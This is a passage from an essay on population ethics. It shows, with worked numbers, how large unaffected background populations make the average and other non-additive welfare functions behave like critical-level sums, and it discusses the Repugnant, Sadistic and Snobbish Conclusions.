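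Starting the range at 3 gives more definite answers. The ten happy people then rank above the 2,000, but the person at -1 also ranks above the two people at 1, which is the Sadistic Conclusion again.

Nebel accepts Broome's objection that it is arbitrary to expect gaps in the ranking here. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story, a student has to choose between fighting in the war and caring for his mother, and neither option seems better because honour and love are such different values. But A+ differs from A only in having more lives worth living, so there is no conflict between values. Nebel attributes to Bader the more radical proposal that we can never compare populations of different sizes. This avoids every paradox in this area, but it also implies that adding a life of torture doesn't make the world worse.

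Thomas suggests that vagueness may leave room for more theories. It may be indeterminate whether some populations are better than others, just as it is indeterminate how many grains make a heap. That would explain why nobody can find the critical level, although it wouldn't help with cases like the million people in agony, where the verdict seems clear.

### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

The theorems can also make the Repugnant Conclusion easier to accept, because every function that avoids it has some other result that many people find worse. According to *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary*, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers agreed in *Utilitas* in 2021 that avoiding it should no longer be the main aim of research. Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that repugnant implications are more common than people thought, and that even the average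 has them when people are added to an existing population.

The theorems also matter less if we only care about populations that could exist, because they cover populations of any size. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, prove that some functions satisfy bounded versions of all the conditions. This doesn't help total utilitarians much, since the sum's ranking in the large-population case needs only 2,000 people.

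Total utilitarians sometimes reply that we misjudge lives at 0.1. Perhaps most comfortable lives today are barely worth living. If so, 2,000 people at 0.1 live much as we do, and it is less strange that their existence could be better than that of ten people in bliss. Nebel responds that the sum also implies a negative version of the Repugnant Conclusion: for any number of horrible lives, some larger number of lives just below zero is worse. A million people tortured at -100 have a total of -100 million, and 1.1 billion people at -0.1 have a total of -110 million. If our own lives are at 0.1, those 1.1 billion people are only slightly worse off than we are, and it is very hard to believe that their existence would be worse than a million lives of torture. Raising the zero level to make the Repugnant Conclusion easier to accept therefore makes the negative version harder to accept.

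## How unaffected people change the verdicts

Most of the populations compared so far were whole worlds. In real choices, whoever we create or help joins the people who have already lived and those who live elsewhere. Under a non-additive function, these unaffected people can change which option ranks higher, as McMahan's past million people did under the average. Tarsney and Thomas prove more generally that if the unaffected population is large enough, the average and many other non-additive functions rank options the same way some additive function does.

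### The average in a crowd

Suppose we can create either 10 people at 10 or 2,000 people at 3. If nobody else exists, the average ranks the ten first, by 10 to 3. Now add a background of N people at 2. The averages become

ten people: (100 + 2N) / (10 + N) = 2 + 80 / (10 + N)

2,000 people: (6,000 + 2N) / (2,000 + N) = 2 + 2,000 / (2,000 + N)

The 80 and the 2,000 are the two groups' critical-level scores with c = 2, so each newcomer counts for their welfare minus 2. To get the average, we divide each score by the total population. When N is small, the larger group has a much larger divisor, so it loses. When N is a million, the divisors are almost the same, so the group with the higher critical-level score wins.

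The 2,000 people come out ahead when 2,000 × (10 + N) is more than 80 × (2,000 + N), that is, when N is more than 140,000 / 1,920, or about 72.9.

| People at 2 in the background | Average with the ten | Average with the 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 72 | 2.9756 | 2.9653 |
| 73 | 2.9639 | 2.9648 |
| 10,000 | 2.0080 | 2.1667 |

The same steps work for any two options. If one adds n1 people with a critical-level score of S1, and the other adds n2 people with a lower score of S2, the first has the higher average once

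N > (n1 × S2 - n2 × S1) / (S1 - S2)

The critical level equals the background's average. If the background is at 4, people at 3 lower the average, and the ten rank first however large N is. If the background is at 2.9, the critical-level scores are closer together, at 71 and 200, and it takes a background of 1,086 people to reverse the ranking. If the background is at 0, the critical-level sum is the plain sum. In the large-population case, the average then ranks the 2,000 people at 0.1 above the ten at 10 once the background has more than 1,980 people.

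### Other functions that turn into sums

As the number of unaffected people grows, variable-value functions approach the same critical-level sum as the average does. No fixed number of unaffected people is enough for all of these functions, because some behave like the total up to enormous population sizes. The version we used earlier, 100 × Tot / (100 + n), ranks the 2,000 people at 3 above the ten by 286 to 91 if nobody else exists. If more than 218 unaffected people at 4 also exist, it ranks the ten first.

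The gap penalty becomes a prioritarian function. With a = 1/4, each gap between two people lowers the score by the gap divided by 2n. In a large population, the gap between two newcomers therefore costs almost nothing, but each newcomer also has a gap with everyone in the background, and together those gaps cost half the average distance. A newcomer at w ends up contributing

f(w) = w - 1/2 × (average distance between w and the background's levels) + a constant

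where the constant depends on how unequal the background is. An extra unit of welfare adds 1.5 for someone below everyone in the background, 0.5 for someone above everyone, and something in between for the rest.

This can reverse the verdict that made the gap penalty attractive. Suppose the background is at 0. Both members of the pair are then above everybody else at either (10, 10) or (2, 19), so a unit of welfare counts for about half whichever of them gets it. Once there are 14 people at 0, the gap penalty ranks (2, 19) above (10, 10) because its total is higher. With a large background at 6, (10, 10) still ranks higher, by 16 to 12.5.

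Tarsney and Thomas prove the same kind of result for any function that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the total or the average, provided the penalty varies smoothly with the proportions of people at each welfare level.

Rank-discounted functions approach the plain sum if their weights level off above zero and no newcomer is worse off than the worst-off person in the background. Each newcomer then has so many people below them that their weight is close to the minimum. The geometric version, with weights of 0.8, 0.8² and so on, doesn't approach a sum because its weights fall towards zero.

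### The Snobbish Conclusion

Tarsney and Thomas illustrate the problem with a background of N people at 100. We can add two people at 99, or one at 98 and one at 1,000. If each weight is b times the one before, the first option scores higher by

b - b² - 900 × b^(N + 2)

The last term comes from the person at 1,000, who has the smallest weight because they are the best off. That weight approaches zero as N grows, while the weight on the worst-off newcomer's one-unit gain stays the same. With b = 0.8, the two people at 99 are the better addition if the background has at least 37 people. If at least 31 people are at 100, adding a third newcomer at 99.9 makes the outcome worse.

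As the background grows, the function's ranking approaches a form of leximin whose critical level is the welfare of the best-off person in the background. This leads to what Tarsney and Thomas call the *Snobbish Conclusion*. Adding one excellent life, slightly worse than the best in the background, can make things so much worse that no number of even better lives makes up for it. With fifty people at welfare 100, adding one at 99.9 lowers the score by about 0.08. Adding any number of people at 1,000 then raises it by less than 0.05.

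"This seems crazy to us", they write, and it is hard to disagree. The verdict would make some sense to them if the function treated every new life as bad, or if the new person made the population much more unequal. But the same function would count adding a life at 99.9 as an improvement if everyone else were at 90.

### Counting mice

These results matter in practice only if real backgrounds are large. Fewer than 10^10 people are alive now, and about 10^11 have ever lived. Animals add far more. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10^11 wild mammals were alive at any one time and that a tenth of them died each year, which gives at least 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20. They are much less confident about life elsewhere, but the universe is at least 100 times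 as large as the part we could ever reach, so if life arises in many places, at least 99% of it is beyond our reach.

Nobody knows how well small animals' lives go. Most die young, so their average welfare is probably close to zero, and perhaps a little below it. If so, average utilitarianism ranks choices much as a critical-level sum with a critical level of about zero would, which is nearly the same as the plain sum. An average utilitarian who counts mice should then agree with total utilitarians about most choices, including the ones that made average utilitarianism look better.

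One objection is that a mouse shouldn't count as a whole individual. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests a weight of 1/50 for mice, which would reduce the number of past mammals to about 10^16. We could go further and weight animals by lifespan and by neurons in the cortex. The estimate implies about 6.6 × 10^18 years of mammal life. If we divide that by a human lifespan of 100 years, and by 2,875, roughly the ratio of human to mouse cortical neurons, we get about 10^13, which is still a thousand times the number of people alive today. If we leave out animals, past humans outnumber living ones by more than ten to one.

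The reply works for choices that affect only living people. For choices that affect the distant future, 10^13 may not be enough. Tarsney and Thomas imagine a present generation of 10^10 people with welfare 1 and a background population with welfare 0. There is a 50% risk of a catastrophe that would prevent the existence of 10^17 future people, each with welfare 2. The table gives the average welfare that the present generation should be willing to give up to cut the risk by one in a billion.

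| Function | Background | Sacrifice per person |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 0.000000002 |
| Average | 10^13 | 0.000004 |
| Average | 10^20 | 0.02 |
| Plain sum | Any | 0.02 |

If there are no unaffected people, the number of future people hardly matters to the average utilitarian, because future people would make up nearly the whole population however many there were. With 10^13 unaffected people, the sacrifice is 2,000 times larger than with none, but still 1/5,000 of the sacrifice under the sum. So the average gives the same verdict as the sum about the future of humanity only if we count animals generously or assume that there are many populated planets.

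### Ignoring the past

An average utilitarian might instead average only over people whom present choices could still affect. That would exclude the pharaohs, the prehistoric mammals and any distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas first object that we have reason to make the world better, and that it is harder to explain why we should improve only the part that lies ahead of us. This is unlikely to persuade anyone who already finds it absurd that the welfare of ancient Egyptians should bear on whether to have a child.

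Their second reply is more troubling because it doesn't depend on how we feel about the past. Suppose Ann chooses first and Bob later, and each wants the highest average among people alive at the time of their own choice or afterwards. Ann can create one person at 0, who will die before Bob chooses, or one person at -1, who will live on. Bob can then create one person at 6 or three people at 5.

| Ann creates | Bob creates | Average from Ann's position | Average from Bob's position |
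|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0 | One at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| One at 0 | Three at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| One at -1 | One at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One at -1 | Three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob will choose the one person at 6, and her average will be 3. If she creates the person at -1, he will choose the three people at 5, and her average will be 3.5. So she creates the person with the bad life. Yet Ann and Bob, who have the same values and the same information, would both have preferred the second row, where nobody has a bad life. People who maximise the same total can't get into this kind of conflict.

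Even if we ignore the past, a large background population remains, because most of the near future doesn't depend on any particular choice. Our decisions may change which mice are born in the next century, but they will hardly change how many there are at each welfare level, and only those numbers matter to the average. Tarsney and Thomas put this background at 10^12 mammals or more. Most people alive today belong to it too. A million dollars spent on malaria bed nets, for example, changes the lives of only a tiny fraction of humanity.

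The same result applies on a smaller scale to Grill's sum of averages. It compares people only with those born in the same period, but most births in any year happen whatever we choose. A few extra children therefore change that year's average roughly in proportion to a critical-level sum of their welfare, with the year's average as the critical level.

Counting distant people also leaves average utilitarians open to an odd kind of manipulation. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in our galaxy is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian. The two galaxies can exchange messages but can't otherwise affect each other. The Andromedans could create vast numbers of small animals with welfare close to zero and send us the evidence. Our own view would then require us to act much as total utilitarians do, as the Andromedans intended. Tarsney and Thomas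 don't consider this a strong objection, since almost any view leaves its followers open to some kind of exploitation.

### Repugnant additions

In an otherwise empty world, the average avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, while a critical-level sum implies one or the other. A background population removes this advantage. As we saw, the average ranks 2,000 people at 0.1 above ten at 10 when enough others are at 0. Suppose instead that 1,000 people are at 5. Adding ten people in agony at -100 lowers the average to 3.96, while adding 300 people at 0.1 lowers it to 3.87, so an average utilitarian has to prefer adding the people in agony. Tarsney and Thomas point out that variable-value functions have both problems too.

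Spears and Budolfson generalize this argument. They think philosophers have defined the Repugnant Conclusion too narrowly, by comparing two populations with nobody else in existence. If it is repugnant to create a vast number of barely good lives instead of fewer excellent ones, it should be just as repugnant when other people have already lived and died. So they let the definition include an unaffected population, and prove that a wide range of functions imply a severe version of the conclusion, in which adding enough barely good lives, together with any number of terrible ones, can be better than adding any given number of excellent lives.

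The theorem's main premise is that a fixed group of people makes almost no difference to the value of an outcome if enough others are all at one level. The proof has three steps, which we can follow with our own numbers:

1. Start with a huge background at 0.01. If it is large enough, adding ten people at 10 leaves an outcome that is worse than one in which everyone is at 0.02.
2. Add fifty people at -100 to the same background instead, along with people at 0.1. If there are enough people at 0.1, the outcome is better than one in which everyone is at 0.09.
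3. A larger population at 0.09 is better than a smaller one at 0.02, so adding the second group is better than adding the ten happy people.

The average gives this result even without very large numbers. With 60,000 people at 0.1 in the second group, a background of just over 20,000 is enough.

The average can also give the wrong verdict where the sum doesn't. In an example from Spears and Budolfson, ten people are already at -10, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth. Adding the ten gives the higher sum, but adding the 10,000 gives the higher average, about -0.01 compared with -0.5.

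The theorem does not apply to the critical-level sum, the geometric rank-discounted function or the welfare of the worst-off. Spears and Budolfson cover these with a second result, in which tiny benefits can go to people who already exist. Suppose a background population is at -100.1. We can either create ten people at 10, or create ten people at -100 and raise everyone in the background by 0.1. If we rank outcomes by the worst-off person, the second option is better, because that person is at -100 rather than -100.1. Rank-discounting with a factor of 0.8 gives the same ranking if the background has at least 31 people. The plain sum and the critical-level sum give it only if the background has at least 11,001.

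Since every function they consider has some implication of this kind, Spears and Budolfson conclude that repugnance can't help us choose between them.

*What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* mentions the wider definition but uses the narrower one. Anyone who rejects separability has a reason to do the same, because on their view the people who already exist are relevant to which lives we should add. They can say that 10,000 barely good lives are worth creating in a miserable world but not in a happy one.

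Other critics accept the wider definition but deny that all its instances are equally bad. One commenter on *Spears & Budolfson, 'Repugnant conclusions'* (Pablo 2021), an online forum post, argued that the result makes it necessary to distinguish degrees of repugnance, since some people find a world of torture and mild pleasures much harder to accept than anything negative utilitarianism implies. Another raised a version of negative utilitarianism on which welfare never rises above zero. This version has uncomfortable trade-offs between large and small sufferings, but it never accepts torture in exchange for mild pleasures.

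The critics are right that an implication shared by every theory can still be worse in some theories than in others, but this does little to help the average view. Its defenders can now say only that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion given some background populations. If most lives so far have been those of small animals with welfare close to zero, it doesn't avoid the conclusion in our world.

### Neighbours in a crowded world

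Tarsney and Thomas's theorems apply to functions that depend only on how many people are at each welfare level. The relational formula, which subtracts a quarter of the gap between each linked pair, also depends on who is linked to whom, so a large background population doesn't turn it into a sum.

Suppose Ann and Bob are next-door neighbours with welfare 4 and 10, and a million strangers live elsewhere with welfare 2 each. Under the relational formula, the strangers add 2 million to the score whatever happens to Ann and Bob, and the gap between the two neighbours still lowers it by 1.5. Under the ordinary gap penalty, that gap subtracts 1.5 if Ann and Bob are the only people, but only about three millionths if the strangers also exist.

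Someone who thinks that relationships matter in themselves can therefore still disagree with the sum in a world of any size, but only about people who have those relationships. Whether we should help Ann or Carl can still depend on how well Ann's business partner Dora is doing. The Egyptians, the mice and the aliens have no links to Ann or Carl, so they cancel out, just as they do under the sum. The formula also ranks the 2,000 people at 0.1 above the ten at 10, because there are no gaps within either group, however closely its members are linked.

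The formula would differ from the sum in more cases if it counted more links, for example by treating everyone alive at the same time as connected. But a gain to Bob already lowered the score when he had five worse-off neighbours, so with everyone linked, the formula would make it bad to benefit almost anyone in the better-off half of humanity. To avoid this, the formula has to count few links for each person, and it then departs from the sum only when a choice changes a link or the gap between two linked people.
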